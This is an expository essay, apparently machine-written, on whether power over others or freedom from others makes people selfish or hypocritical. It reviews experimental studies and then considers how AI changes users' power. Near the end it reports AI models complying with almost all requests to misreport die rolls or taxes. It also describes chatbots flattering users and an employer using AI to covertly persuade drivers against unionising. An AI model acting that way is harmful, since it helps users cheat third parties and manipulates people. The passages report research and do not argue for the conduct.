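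Imada, Hopthrow and Zibell (2023), in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, tested the mechanism more directly. They reasoned that a bad reputation matters less to powerful people because others can't easily punish them for it. In their first study, 288 students did an online recall task and then said how much they cared what others thought of them. In the second, 300 British adults filled in missing letters in words about dominance or subordination, or in neutral words. In both studies, the groups hardly differed in their concern for reputation, but they also hardly differed in how powerful they felt, so neither study properly tested the hypothesis. For the third study, the researchers modified the recall task, and this version did make people feel more powerful. They still found no evidence that this reduced concern for reputation.

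This counts against the idea that feeling powerful is enough to free people from worrying about disapproval. It is weaker evidence about personal power, because participants wrote about having power over others, and in the first two studies the scale for their sense of power mainly measured influence. Yet an effect was expected because powerful people may be immune from punishment. Someone can remember being in charge of a project without feeling at all safe from what people might do if they turned against her.

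### Games with and without a veto

An experiment with money games comes closer to varying impunity. In *Moral Hypocrisy, Power and Social Preferences*, Rustichini and Villeval (2014) asked 83 people in Lyon which ways of dividing points between two players would be fair, and what they would do themselves. At least a week later, the same people played the games for real money and judged the fairness of the same divisions again.

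In the dictator game, the second player has to accept the division, but in the ultimatum game he can refuse it, leaving both with nothing. In the trust game, the second player decides how much of a tripled sum to return, and the first player can't respond. People chose more selfishly than they had said they would, and the gap was larger in the dictator and trust games, where the other player couldn't react, than in the ultimatum game. Players who behaved more selfishly in those two games also tended to revise their idea of fairness afterwards to fit what they had done, though the most selfish didn't revise it enough to make their own choice count as fair.

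That seems to fit the idea that impunity makes people lenient with themselves. But even a thoroughly selfish player has reason to make a decent offer in the ultimatum game, because the other player may reject a stingy one and leave him with nothing. Keeping his word there doesn't necessarily show more integrity than breaking it in the dictator game. The other player's veto also reduces both his control over that player's earnings and his safety from retaliation, so the two games differ in both kinds of power.

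The players' judgments also differed from the double standards found in 2010. No player condemned another for a choice he excused in himself. Even when participants judged the dictator game from the recipient's side, the middle of the range they called fair was below an equal share. They seem to have thought the stronger player was entitled to somewhat more, whichever side they were on.

### Could freedom alone make someone a hypocrite?

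If social power mainly makes people stricter with others, and personal power mainly makes them more lenient with themselves, each would increase hypocrisy, and a person with both would be most at risk. A manager might be strict about her staff's expense claims but careful with her own, because the finance department checks them. The owner of a private company has both kinds of power, so he can reject an employee's lunch receipt and then charge his own holiday to the business, though the tax office may catch him.

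Researchers could test this with expense claims. Some participants would rule on other people's claims and some wouldn't. Within each group, half would know that someone was going to check their own claims, and half would know that nobody could. Everyone would then submit a claim and judge an identical one from a stranger, which would show whether the same people were strict with others and lenient with themselves. If the inference above is right, ruling on claims should mostly affect how participants judge the stranger, and freedom from checks should mostly affect what they claim for themselves.

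Personal power may not lead to hypocrisy even by this route. Hypocrites usually want to look good, and condemning someone else's behaviour is an easy way to do it. *Being good to look good* supports this with four studies that linked a self-described strong moral character to double standards among people concerned about their reputation. Someone who has stopped caring what others think has less need to appear virtuous. The furniture maker may leave some cash sales out of his accounts, but if his neighbour does the same, he has little to gain by pretending to be shocked.

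## Does either kind of power increase selfish behaviour?

Lord Acton, the historian who wrote in 1887 that power tends to corrupt, blamed great men's influence over other people. David Kipnis, who published some of the first experiments on the question in the 1970s, blamed powerful people's belief that they control what happens to them. Acton's explanation concerns social power, while Kipnis's is closer to personal control. Cislak and colleagues side with Acton, and their surveys are often the first evidence people cite for the claim that only one kind of power corrupts.

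Selfish behaviour means taking something for oneself at other people's expense, but it can be hard to tell when a leader is doing that. Rus (2009), in *The Dark Side of Leadership*, points out that leaders may have a fair claim to earn more than their subordinates, so a leader can take a large share of the bonus budget without feeling greedy. Experimenters can avoid most of this ambiguity by designing the selfish choice so that other people lose more than the leader gains.

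### Two effects that hide each other

Cislak and colleagues think a high position gives people power over others, which makes them behave worse, and control over their own lives, which makes them behave better. They looked for both effects in three surveys. In the first, 793 people in Poland, mostly young women, rated their power over others, their control over their lives and how argumentative they were. In the second, 445 American employees said how much they agreed with statements such as "I'm perfectly willing to profit at the expense of others", which measure what the researchers call exploitativeness. In the third, 557 Polish employees, from assistants to top managers, answered questions about both aggression and exploitativeness.

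The table gives each survey's results in two forms. The simple correlations relate bad behaviour to either power over others or personal control, without accounting for the other. The adjusted figures show roughly how many points bad behaviour rises for each extra point of one, among people with equal levels of the other.

| Survey | Outcome | Power over others: correlation | Power over others: adjusted | Personal control: correlation | Personal control: adjusted |
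|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 793 adults, Poland | aggression | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.01 | −0.17 |
| 445 employees, US | exploitativeness | 0.09 | 0.11 | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| 557 employees, Poland | both | 0.12 and 0.09 | 0.16 | −0.05 and −0.10 | −0.31 |

In the first survey, personal control had almost no correlation with aggression, but the relationship was clearly negative after adjusting for power over others. This can happen because people who felt in control of their lives also tended to have power over others (the correlation was 0.44). The published correlations imply that, among people with equal power over others, someone one standard deviation higher in personal control was about 0.09 standard deviations less aggressive. But people that much higher in control were also, on average, 0.44 standard deviations higher in power. Each standard deviation of power went with 0.22 standard deviations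 more aggression, which adds 0.10. The two amounts nearly cancel, leaving a simple correlation of about 0.01.

The effect of rank in the third survey was similar. Top managers scored 2.65 points higher than ordinary employees on power over others, which by the researchers' estimates should make them 0.42 points more antisocial. They also scored 0.89 points higher on personal control, which should make them 0.27 points less antisocial. The net difference is only 0.15 points, and the three ranks didn't differ significantly in either aggression or exploitativeness. Cislak and colleagues conclude that earlier studies may have underestimated how much power over others corrupts. One could equally conclude that promoting someone will make little difference to how she behaves, because it usually gives her more of both kinds of power.

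The effects are also very small. Together, the two kinds of power account for about 2 to 4 per cent of the variation in aggression or exploitativeness, as calculated from the correlations. In the American survey, the result for personal control just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

Cislak and colleagues acknowledge that the surveys can't show what causes what. Someone who quarrels with everybody may lose friends and jobs and then feel that her life is out of control. The wording of the questions may also create part of the link. One statement in the aggression questionnaire begins "I can't help getting into arguments", and a person who agrees with it is also reporting a lack of control. Employees interviewed at work also have good reason not to admit that they exploit others.

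The adjusted figures are hard to interpret because they depend on people whose scores for social and personal power don't match. For example, someone with a lot of power over others but little control over her own life might be a department head with forty staff, a hostile director and a sick child. She may snap at people because she is exhausted, not because she has authority.

The bigger problem for the distinction between social and personal power is that Cislak and colleagues measured control over one's life, not freedom from others. They say this themselves, and they expect personal control to reduce stereotyping and power over others to increase it, the opposite of what Lammers, Stoker and Stapel reported in 2009. The two sets of findings needn't conflict. A surgeon who is content with her life but can't operate without nurses would score high on personal control, while a man who lives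 alone on an inheritance and feels adrift would score low. The surveys suggest that the surgeon is slightly less likely to exploit people, but they provide very little evidence about the man.

### Leaders who could take money from their followers

Experiments with real money can show how people behave when they can earn more by being selfish. In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned business students to be leaders or followers, and analysed the decisions of 149 leaders. Each leader had either one follower or three, and chose how much they and their followers would earn. Some leaders could choose from the first three options in the table, and others from all four.

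| Option | Leader gets | A single follower gets | Each of three followers gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | €11.00 | €9.50 | €9.50 |
| Equal | €10.50 | €10.50 | €10.50 |
| Selfish | €13.50 | €6.50 | €8.50 |
| Very selfish | €18.50 | €0.50 | €6.50 |

Every extra euro the leader took cost the followers a total of €1.20. The instructions labelled the first option as the default but didn't label any of the others as selfish.

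Leaders read about their role and then, before choosing, filled in a questionnaire about three moral dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give a patient in pain an overdose of painkillers. The researchers scored how much weight each leader gave to principles like justice and the common good, rather than to self-interest, other people's approval or existing rules. Leaders with three followers scored about 6 points lower out of 100 than leaders with one, a little under half a standard deviation. The number of options did not significantly affect their reasoning.

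The leaders' actual choices showed the opposite pattern. Of the 76 leaders with three options, 19 (25 per cent) took money from their followers, compared with 37 of the 73 with four options (51 per cent). This difference is hard to attribute to chance. The number of followers made little difference, since 33 of the 85 leaders with one follower took money (39 per cent), as did 23 of the 64 with three (36 per cent).

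Giurge and colleagues' experiment compares different amounts of social power and keeps personal power constant, although they call the range of options "power to", which may sound like personal power. Leaders with three options and leaders with four were equally free, because their followers couldn't refuse a division or punish anyone for it. The fourth option only let the leader take more from other people.

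The design was not new. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, had used almost the same payouts, in Swiss francs, with 162 leaders at a Swiss university. The table shows how many leaders took money from their followers in each study. (The Swiss figures are estimates from a statistical model.)

| Study | One follower, three options | Three followers, three options | One follower, four options | Three followers, four options |
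|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bendahan and colleagues | 39% | 61% | 59% | 78% |
| Giurge and colleagues | 24% | 26% | 53% | 47% |

In both studies, leaders with more options were more selfish. Leaders with more followers also took money more often, but only in the Swiss study. This may be because three followers shared the loss. When a leader took the selfish option, a single follower lost 60 points, while each of three followers lost only 20. Bendahan and colleagues accept that leaders may have felt they were doing less harm to each person, and compare them to officials who steal a little from every taxpayer. The moral dilemmas may explain why the later study didn't find the same effect. Its leaders took money less often in all four conditions, perhaps because they had just been thinking about right and wrong.

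Giurge and colleagues also report suggestive evidence that having more followers made leaders more selfish by making their moral reasoning less principled. This is doubtful, because the link lost statistical significance in some of their own additional analyses and relies on an odd way of scoring the choices. They gave the default 1 point for self-interest, the equal split 2, the selfish option 3 and the very selfish option 4. A leader who gave up 50 cents so that everybody earned the same therefore counted as more self-interested than one who left the default alone. Leaders with three followers chose the equal split more often than leaders with one (44 against 34 per cent), so the scoring made them look more selfish than they were.

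### A weaker conscience or a bigger bribe?

The effect of the extra option doesn't depend on the scoring, but its meaning is unclear, because the option that Giurge and colleagues added was also the most profitable. Bendahan and colleagues explain how power might corrupt with a simple formula for what a leader gets out of a decision:

benefit = L + gx − k(p) × max(x − n, 0)

Here L is the money she starts with, x is how far she shifts the division in her own favour, and g is her gain from each step. The people around her will accept a shift of up to n, and each step beyond that causes her discomfort k. Bendahan and colleagues assume that k falls as her power p rises. If k falls below g, the gain outweighs the discomfort, and she takes as much as she can.

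But people may feel bad about breaking a norm at all, whatever the amount. Suppose a leader would feel as bad about cheating her follower as about losing €5. She won't do it for the €2.50 that the selfish option brings, but she will for the €7.50 that the very selfish one brings, even though she cares about the norm as much as before. The leaders' choices fit neither account perfectly. According to the formula, anyone willing to break the norm should choose the very selfish option, yet 21 of the 37 leaders who took money when they had four options chose the selfish one.

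The very selfish option might also have made the selfish one look decent by comparison. Giurge and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the proportion choosing the milder option rose only from 25 to 29 per cent, while another 22 per cent chose the new one. But some people who would have taken €2.50 presumably took €7.50 once they could, so others must have replaced them at the milder option, and those people might otherwise have been fair. Giurge and colleagues suggest an experiment in which every leader has exactly one selfish option, small for some and large for others. This would remove the problem, but it still wouldn't separate the effect of power from the effect of temptation.

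This matters for the claim that power corrupts, which people usually take to mean that power changes the person. It may not matter to a company deciding how much discretion to give its managers, because power outside the laboratory usually brings temptation with it. Crooked suppliers will offer larger bribes to a purchasing manager who can approve contracts worth £5 million than to one who can approve only £5,000.

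A second experiment by Bendahan and colleagues comes closer to showing such a change, because the researchers followed the same leaders over 15 rounds. Before anyone knew who would lead, they asked all the students what a responsible leader should do. Only 3 per cent chose the selfish option, and everybody heard the result. In the first five rounds, all 168 leaders had one follower each and three options to choose from. In the next five, 72 of the leaders had three followers each, and in the last five these 72 could also choose a very selfish option.

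Among the leaders who gained power, the estimated chance of choosing selfishly in all five rounds rose from 20 per cent to 25 per cent with the extra followers, and to 39 per cent with the extra option. It stayed at around 14 per cent among leaders who gained no power. Some leaders had said beforehand that a responsible leader wouldn't be selfish. Of these, 47 per cent of those without extra power kept to this throughout the last ten rounds, compared with 19 per cent of those with it. Failing to do so is a form of moral hypocrisy. The leaders earned an average of $59, so they had more at stake than in most such experiments. But the largest increase in selfish choices again came when the most profitable option appeared.

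### What can reverse the effect

*Power can increase but also decrease cheating depending on what thoughts are validated* (Lamprinakos, Santos and colleagues, 2024) proposes that feeling powerful makes people more confident in whatever is already on their minds. If power corrupts people in general, by contrast, it should make most of them behave worse whatever they were thinking or feeling beforehand. The researchers asked participants to write down three good or three bad things about cheating before giving them the recall task.

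In the first experiment, 308 Greek students rated how likely they were to be unfaithful to a partner on a nine-point scale. Among students who remembered having power, those who had written good things about cheating averaged 4.81, and those who had written bad things averaged 2.54. Among students who remembered someone having power over them, the averages were 3.93 and 3.28.

The second experiment measured actual cheating. The researchers paid 345 people online for solving number puzzles, then pretended the computer had lost the answers and asked them how many they had solved. The table shows the average number of extra puzzles they claimed.

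| Earlier thoughts about cheating | Remembered having power | Remembered lacking power |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 7.0 | 5.8 |
| Unfavourable | 2.6 | 4.4 |

A set of anagrams gave a similar pattern. Averaged over both kinds of thoughts, power had no significant effect on cheating in either experiment.

The evidence that power changed how much people relied on their thoughts is better than the evidence that it made either group cheat more or less. With the number puzzles, for example, neither difference between the powerful and the powerless was statistically significant on its own. There was also no neutral group, so the difference might have arisen because powerlessness made people trust their thoughts less. People who had just listed the advantages of cheating might have guessed that the researchers expected them to cheat, although this doesn't explain why remembering power would strengthen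 the effect.

Other research suggests that the effect of power may depend on lasting differences between people. Bendahan and colleagues describe an earlier study in which power made people more self-interested if they had a weak moral identity, meaning that being a good person wasn't central to how they saw themselves. The Rotterdam School of Management describes a study by Marius van Dijke and colleagues in which power made less selfish people more helpful at work and made others less helpful.

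Bendahan and colleagues found less encouraging results for honesty, which they measured with a personality questionnaire several weeks before the game. Honest leaders were less selfish at the start, but extra power increased their selfishness about as much as everyone else's. Power had more than twice as large an effect on leaders with high testosterone as on those with low testosterone. The researchers measured the hormone in saliva and didn't administer it, so something else about these leaders may explain the difference. The results on honesty and moral identity could both be right if saying that one is honest differs from caring about it, or if honest people find it easy to tell themselves that taking a bigger share isn't dishonest.

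The effect of power also depends on who benefits. Giurge and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by David Dubois, Derek Rucker and Adam Galinsky, who found that power made people more willing to lie for their own benefit but less willing to lie for someone else's. An employee with authority might therefore be more likely to pad her own expenses and less likely to lie for a colleague who did the same.

### When power feels like a duty

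Tost (2015), in *When, why, and how do powerholders "feel the power"?*, argues that controlling things other people need tends to make powerful people feel responsible for them, and so pay more attention to others' views and needs. She thinks the usual laboratory methods hide this effect. A student asked to remember being in charge may think of what she was able to do, but she doesn't have people waiting for her decisions, as someone currently in charge does.

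Powerful people probably feel more responsible for the group they lead when they identify with it more strongly. Scholl, Sassenberg and colleagues (2018) connect the two in *Highly identified powerholders feel responsible*. A head nurse who thinks of the ward as "us" should then feel more responsible for it than an outside consultant with the same authority.

Giurge and colleagues argue that demand effects may explain the results of many of these experiments, and that surveys can't show whether power makes people responsible or responsible people get power. The leaders in their own study had real power and often used it selfishly. But those leaders made only one decision, didn't know which students in the room were their followers, and would never have to work with them. The game therefore left out most of what might make a real manager feel responsible.

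If Tost is right, responsibility restrains people with social power more than people with only personal power, because people can feel this kind of responsibility only for those who depend on them. The furniture maker has no staff to feel responsible for or to exploit, though he could still overcharge a customer who doesn't know the price of oak.

### Is impunity the harmful part of personal power?

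Of the three parts of personal power, impunity seems the most likely to make people selfish, because it removes one of their main reasons for behaving well. Independence might even make them less selfish, since someone who needs nothing from others may have less reason to take from them.

None of the surveys or money experiments tested this. The leaders who took money were safe from their followers in every condition, just as everyone who rolled the dice in the 2010 lottery could lie about the result. Bendahan and colleagues suggest that future experiments include some chance of getting caught. Giurge and colleagues found a hint by accident. They had excluded 14 leaders whose sessions were so small that leaders and followers might identify one another. When they included these leaders, the effect of having more options was no longer significant in most of their analyses, and they suggest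 that leaders may hold back when they know who their followers are. The hint comes from very few people, and sympathy for followers they could identify would explain it as well as fear of being identified.

People are accountable if they expect to have to justify their actions to someone. *Leader power and self-serving behavior* (Rus, van Knippenberg and van Knippenberg, 2012) reports three studies, which found that powerful leaders behaved less selfishly when they were accountable than when they weren't. Accountability made less difference to leaders with little power. This suggests that a lack of accountability is most harmful in people who have a lot of power over others, possibly because they have more opportunities to act selfishly that only accountability would stop them from taking.

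Pitesa and Thau (2013), in *Masters of the universe*, found something similar when people invested other people's money. A fund manager who keeps a share of the profits but bears none of the losses has an incentive to gamble. In their three studies, power made people more likely to serve themselves in this situation, unless they had to answer for how they made their decisions rather than for the outcomes. A manager who is judged only on results may hope that a reckless bet succeeds and nobody asks about it. If she has to explain her reasoning whatever the result, she must justify the bet even when it succeeds.

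However, people can be accountable without facing punishment. Someone who has to explain herself to a committee that can't punish her may still behave better to avoid embarrassment. The experiments therefore don't show that the threat of punishment is what restrains powerful people. They also involved people who had power over others or were handling others' money, so they don't show whether impunity makes people selfish when they control nobody.

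Fear of losing power may also make people selfish, which complicates the idea that safety does. *Fear of losing power corrupts those who wield it* (Wisse, Rus and colleagues, 2019) studied leaders and their subordinates in real organisations and also ran an experiment with an imagined situation. Leaders who were more afraid of losing their power behaved more selfishly, especially in competitive organisations. In the field studies, the selfishness might have caused the fear, since leaders who misuse their position have good reason to worry about losing it. But a leader who expects to be dismissed soon may also take what he can while nobody is checking. Threatening to remove leaders might therefore make some of them more selfish, while requiring them to explain their decisions might not.

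The other complication comes from an experiment by Michel Handgraaf and colleagues, which Giurge and colleagues summarise. More power made people more selfish in dividing money, but the effect was weaker when the other person was completely powerless. People may be more aware that someone depends on their goodwill when he cannot retaliate at all. This fits Tost's argument about responsibility. It also means that having a little power to retaliate could sometimes lead to worse treatment for a weaker person, because the stronger one starts to see him as an opponent.

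Accountability doesn't always protect outsiders either. In *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism*, Wildschut, van Horen and Hart (2015) used a game in which players could cooperate or compete. Groups usually behave more competitively than individuals, and the study found that accountability widened this gap. The researchers attribute this to pressure on members to favour their own group. For example, a sales director who has to justify her decisions to shareholders may be careful with the company's money but treat its customers ruthlessly.

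Hoeft and Mill (2024) came close to isolating impunity with a game in which four players could contribute to a common fund. They randomly gave one player the right to punish the other three, who couldn't punish him back, and left the players' other incentives unchanged. He gained power over the others and kept his own immunity, so his behaviour alone can't show whether the power or the immunity mattered. A second version in which he could still punish the other three, but they could jointly fine him, would help separate the two. A third in which nobody could punish anyone would show how people behave when they have impunity but no power to punish others, which is the case that matters most for someone like the furniture maker.

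## Which kind of power does AI give the person who uses it?

AI-granted capability, meaning what a person can do with AI that she couldn't do alone, can start out as either personal or social power. It is personal power if it mainly changes what happens to her, as when she uses AI to manage without an assistant, and social power if it mainly changes what happens to somebody else, as when an employer uses AI to read his employees' messages.

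### Four people who use AI

An analyst at an insurance company used to need a programmer to extract her data, a statistician to check her models and a colleague who wrote well to fix her reports. She now does all of this with a chatbot. A founder runs an online shop with AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, instead of hiring ten people. A woman with a rare illness uses AI to understand the research on it and to look for flaws in her reasoning before she chooses a treatment. The owner of a haulage firm has an AI system read his drivers' work messages, identify the unhappy drivers and write each of them a personal message arguing against joining a union.

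The table scores how AI changes each person's power, from −3 (a large loss) through 0 (no change) to 3 (a large gain). The scores are judgements, not measurements. They describe the initial change, before anyone has used their new freedom to get something else.

| Person | Independence | Personal control | Impunity | Influence over others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Founder | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
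| Patient | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Haulage owner | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The analyst no longer needs her colleagues, but she still needs her employer. Her independence from colleagues is plausible, since *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people working alone with generative AI performed nearly as well as teams. But she has no more influence over her colleagues' pay and prospects than before, and her boss can dismiss her just as easily.

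The founder gains the most freedom, because AI agents don't resign, strike or ask for a rise. He scores 1 for impunity because he has no bookkeeper who might tell the tax office about a second set of accounts, although the tax office can still find out for itself. He scores −1 for power over others because, unlike an ordinary employer, he sets nobody's wages or hours. If he couldn't have started the business without AI, that −1 would become a small gain, since he would have gained customers and suppliers.

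The patient makes better decisions about her own body, whether or not anyone asks for her advice. Other people with the illness may start asking for it, which would give her what French and Raven called expert power.

The haulage owner's new power is social from the start. The system is useful to him only because it changes what his drivers do or lets him act on what they write. It also lets him employ one or two fewer supervisors, and he may escape blame if the drivers never learn about it, but these are side benefits. The kind of power he has doesn't depend on his motives, since a clinic that used AI to persuade patients to take their tablets would have the same kind.

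### What users say they gain

The closest evidence on real users comes from *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore in 2025. Nearly all of them kept video diaries and gave two-hour interviews at home or at work. People most often described becoming more able to shape their own lives. They said they finished tasks faster, thought more clearly and understood their own feelings better. Few felt more able to deal with institutions, and participants generally didn't feel that AI gave them any power over the labour market, the government or the technology itself.

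This fits the scores for the analyst and the patient, but some participants also gained influence over other people. A salesman called Teddy (all the names are pseudonyms) had built AI tools to assess potential customers' personalities. A woman in Singapore said that male colleagues took her more seriously once AI was helping her with emails and meetings. A New Yorker credited AI with helping her get an abusive manager fired. Only Teddy had set out to study people in order to influence them, so ordinary uses of AI can bring a little social power as well as personal power.

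Beacock and colleagues looked for people who used AI every day, so they probably met few who had tried it and felt no stronger. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, paid for the research. The gains were in how strong people felt, and the researchers accept that some may be illusory. People with unstable lives reported the largest gains, while a semiconductor worker who had always felt in charge of his life reported none.

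No published study appears to have measured both social and personal power in people who use AI. Research on psychological empowerment at work comes fairly close. *Perceived Generative AI Complementarity in Relation to Job Engagement and Job Embeddedness* divides empowerment into meaning, competence, self-determination and impact. Self-determination means discretion over how to do one's job, which resembles personal power. Impact means influence over what happens in the organisation, which resembles social power. Reporting the four scores separately, instead of adding them together, would preserve this distinction and could help show which kind of power a person who uses AI has.

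AI doesn't always make people feel more in control. In *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025), participants felt less agency and control when they replied to emails by answering an AI system's questions than when they wrote prompts or replied without AI. Judging by the printed statistics, there were only 12 participants, but they ranked the three methods almost identically. People's sense of control seems to depend on whether they or the AI system takes the lead. In *The New Social Image* (2026), a more competent AI system made people at work feel slightly more capable but less accountable for what they produced.

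Feeling stronger can also go with worse judgement, a particular risk for the patient. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They looked for exchanges that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that didn't reflect their own values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But some users asked the chatbot's permission for everyday decisions, and others sent messages it had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Among rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got more approval than average. Someone who has handed most of her decisions to a machine might therefore score high on a questionnaire about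 felt power.

### Is commanding an AI agent like commanding people?

The founder spends his day giving orders, which may feel to him like orders to staff. *Power and decision making* suggests that people may feel powerful when they deal with digital assistants that resemble low-ranking humans, but says it is unclear whether this has the same consequences as feeling power over humans.

Many users seem to think of AI as a subordinate. Yang's *AI Communication Tone and Consumer Judgment* (2026) found in two experiments that American consumers were more likely to see an AI system as a servant when they paid for it, or when they gave it commands without any exchange. Chatbots can also flatter their users, as courtiers do. Gu and colleagues describe a study in which eleven AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study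 finds* (2026) reports that people who had talked to a flattering chatbot were less likely to apologise or make amends.

But instructions to AI agents don't in themselves give the user social power as defined here, because an agent isn't a person whose life the user can improve or ruin (leaving aside whether AI systems have interests of their own). The insurance manager decides whether eighty people keep their jobs, while the founder's instructions to his agents change nobody's life unless the work reaches a customer or a competitor. If giving orders to agents does feel like authority, the founder gets that feeling without the duties that are supposed to restrain people who have authority, since he has no staff he needs to get to know and nobody who depends on him for a pay rise.

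One narrow comparison suggests that commanding a computer resembles commanding a person. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) relies on people's tendency to underestimate the delay between a deliberate action and its effect. In the second experiment, 47 people pressed a key, a computer voice said "left" or "right", and a ghost on the screen moved that way to win or lose points. Participants underestimated the delay before the voice by about 42 milliseconds, but not the delay between the voice and the ghost's movement. They seem to have felt that they caused the computer's spoken response but not the ghost's movement. An earlier experiment with a human follower instead of a computer found much the same.

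When Didion and colleagues asked directly, however, people who had chosen the direction mostly said that they had caused the movement. People whose key press produced a random direction mostly, and reasonably, said they hadn't. So a user may accept responsibility for an agent's work if someone makes her think about it, even if she has no immediate sense that she did it. The comparison is loose, though, because pressing an arrow key is very different from telling an agent to run the payroll.

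Managers' behaviour suggests that an AI "employee" is neither quite a tool nor a subordinate. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, 23 per cent of whom said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. In the experiment that followed, 813 managers checked documents containing deliberate errors. The researchers told some managers that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents, some that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had written them, and some that a human employee called Alex had.

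The labels made no significant difference on average. But in organisations that already had AI agents on their charts, managers who thought ALEX-3 had written the documents were worse at finding errors than those who thought they had used a tool (0.37 against 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1). They asked for someone else to check the work in 72 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for the tool group. They also took less of the responsibility themselves (42 per cent against 51) and assigned more of it to the AI system. Believing that a human called Alex had written the documents had no such effect. These results come from a preliminary paper and a fairly small subgroup, probably fewer than 200 people across the three labels.

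If the finding holds up, calling an agent an employee may make a manager feel safer from punishment than she is. One manager told the researchers that when AI makes a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". In practice nobody can discipline or fine an AI system, so any penalty will fall on a person. Wiles says in PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone* that "every agent is owned by a person".

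Whether habits learned on AI carry over to people is a separate question. In *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024) had participants spend two and a half minutes writing a funny caption with a partner. The partner was always the AI model GPT-4, but half of the participants believed it was a person. Those who knew it was AI were about half a standard deviation more demanding than the others, though no less polite. They then rated a stranger's caption a little over 0.2 standard deviations lower than the others did, a result that appeared in both of the paper's studies.

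The effect may not come from AI, however. Neither study had a group that wrote captions alone, so a pleasant chat with Alex may have made people kinder, while working with AI left them unchanged. Tey and colleagues also didn't measure how powerful anyone felt. Gu and colleagues think that people may pick up a habit of curt commands from AI and then use it on each other, but they accept that most of the evidence covers only short-term effects. Some of that evidence has little to do with giving orders to an obedient AI. In one study they describe, with 4,171 participants, people cooperated less with humans after meeting bots that had refused to cooperate. According to *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, it is unclear whether people who are rude to AI assistants become ruder to anyone else.

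### Asking a machine to cheat

An employer who wants false invoices has to find a bookkeeper willing to write them. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on what happens when people can ask a machine instead.

In the first main study, 597 Americans saw the results of ten die rolls, and the reported numbers determined their pay, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. One group reported the numbers themselves. The other groups had a simple program report them, and each instructed it in a different way. The second study, with 801 people, let participants in those groups choose whether to use the program, and about half did. The table shows the results, which were nearly the same in both studies.

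| How participants reported the rolls | Honest |
|---|---|
| Typed in each number themselves | 95% |
| Told the program which number to report for each roll | 75% |
| Chose an honest, a partly dishonest or a dishonest set of examples to train the program | 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

The program followed instructions equally well however people gave them, so differences in compliance can't explain the drop from 75 to 15 per cent. Köbis and colleagues think people cheat more when they don't have to spell the cheating out, as when they turn a dial towards profit instead of writing "when you see a 2, say 6".

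Part of the drop may come from how the researchers classified people. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest. Someone picking a setting at random would have counted as honest 14 per cent of the time, almost exactly the figure observed. Some participants may have seen a middle setting as a sensible compromise, not a lie. But the classification doesn't explain all of the extra dishonesty, because the main findings held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of these categories.

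The third study used written instructions, which is how most people now direct AI. Each of 390 participants wrote one set of instructions for a human and one for a chatbot. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and they didn't ask the chatbot to cheat significantly more than the human. Another 975 people and several AI models then carried out the instructions. Many of the people asked to cheat as much as possible reported the rolls honestly, even though they lost money by refusing. But GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 per cent of such requests, and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), complied with 79 per cent.

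In the fourth study, 695 people earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their income, with a 35 per cent tax going to the Red Cross. They intended a chatbot to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and a human agent to declare 85.0 per cent, a small but significant difference. Across the two written tasks, human agents carried out about 25 to 40 per cent of the requests to cheat fully, while the machines carried out about 60 per cent in the tax task and 95 per cent in the dice task.

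The researchers also added warnings to the models' instructions. A general reminder about fairness did little to restrain the three newer models in the dice task. The most effective warning explicitly banned misreporting the rolls, but it was placed at the end of the user's own message, and a dishonest user is unlikely to add it. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so the compliance rates may not apply to current models.

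These experiments don't show that AI made anyone more powerful and therefore more dishonest. Nobody punished cheating in any of the groups, so participants had the same impunity with or without a machine. The machine made them independent of another person's conscience. A bookkeeper who refuses withholds the consent that leaders need from their subordinates, and the founder has lost that check. He may have gained a different one, since instructions to a machine can leave more evidence than spoken instructions to an employee, as Köbis and colleagues note.

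People also don't always behave worse when they delegate. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people behaved more prosocially when they delegated in a game where everyone risks a loss unless the group contributes enough. After trying both kinds of delegation, 74 per cent of Köbis and colleagues' participants said they would rather do such a task themselves.

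### Depending on the provider

If a current model refuses to write a false invoice, it does so mostly because of how the company behind it has trained and restricted it. The founder used to depend on ten people, any of whom might refuse, and now depends on that one company, which can also refuse.

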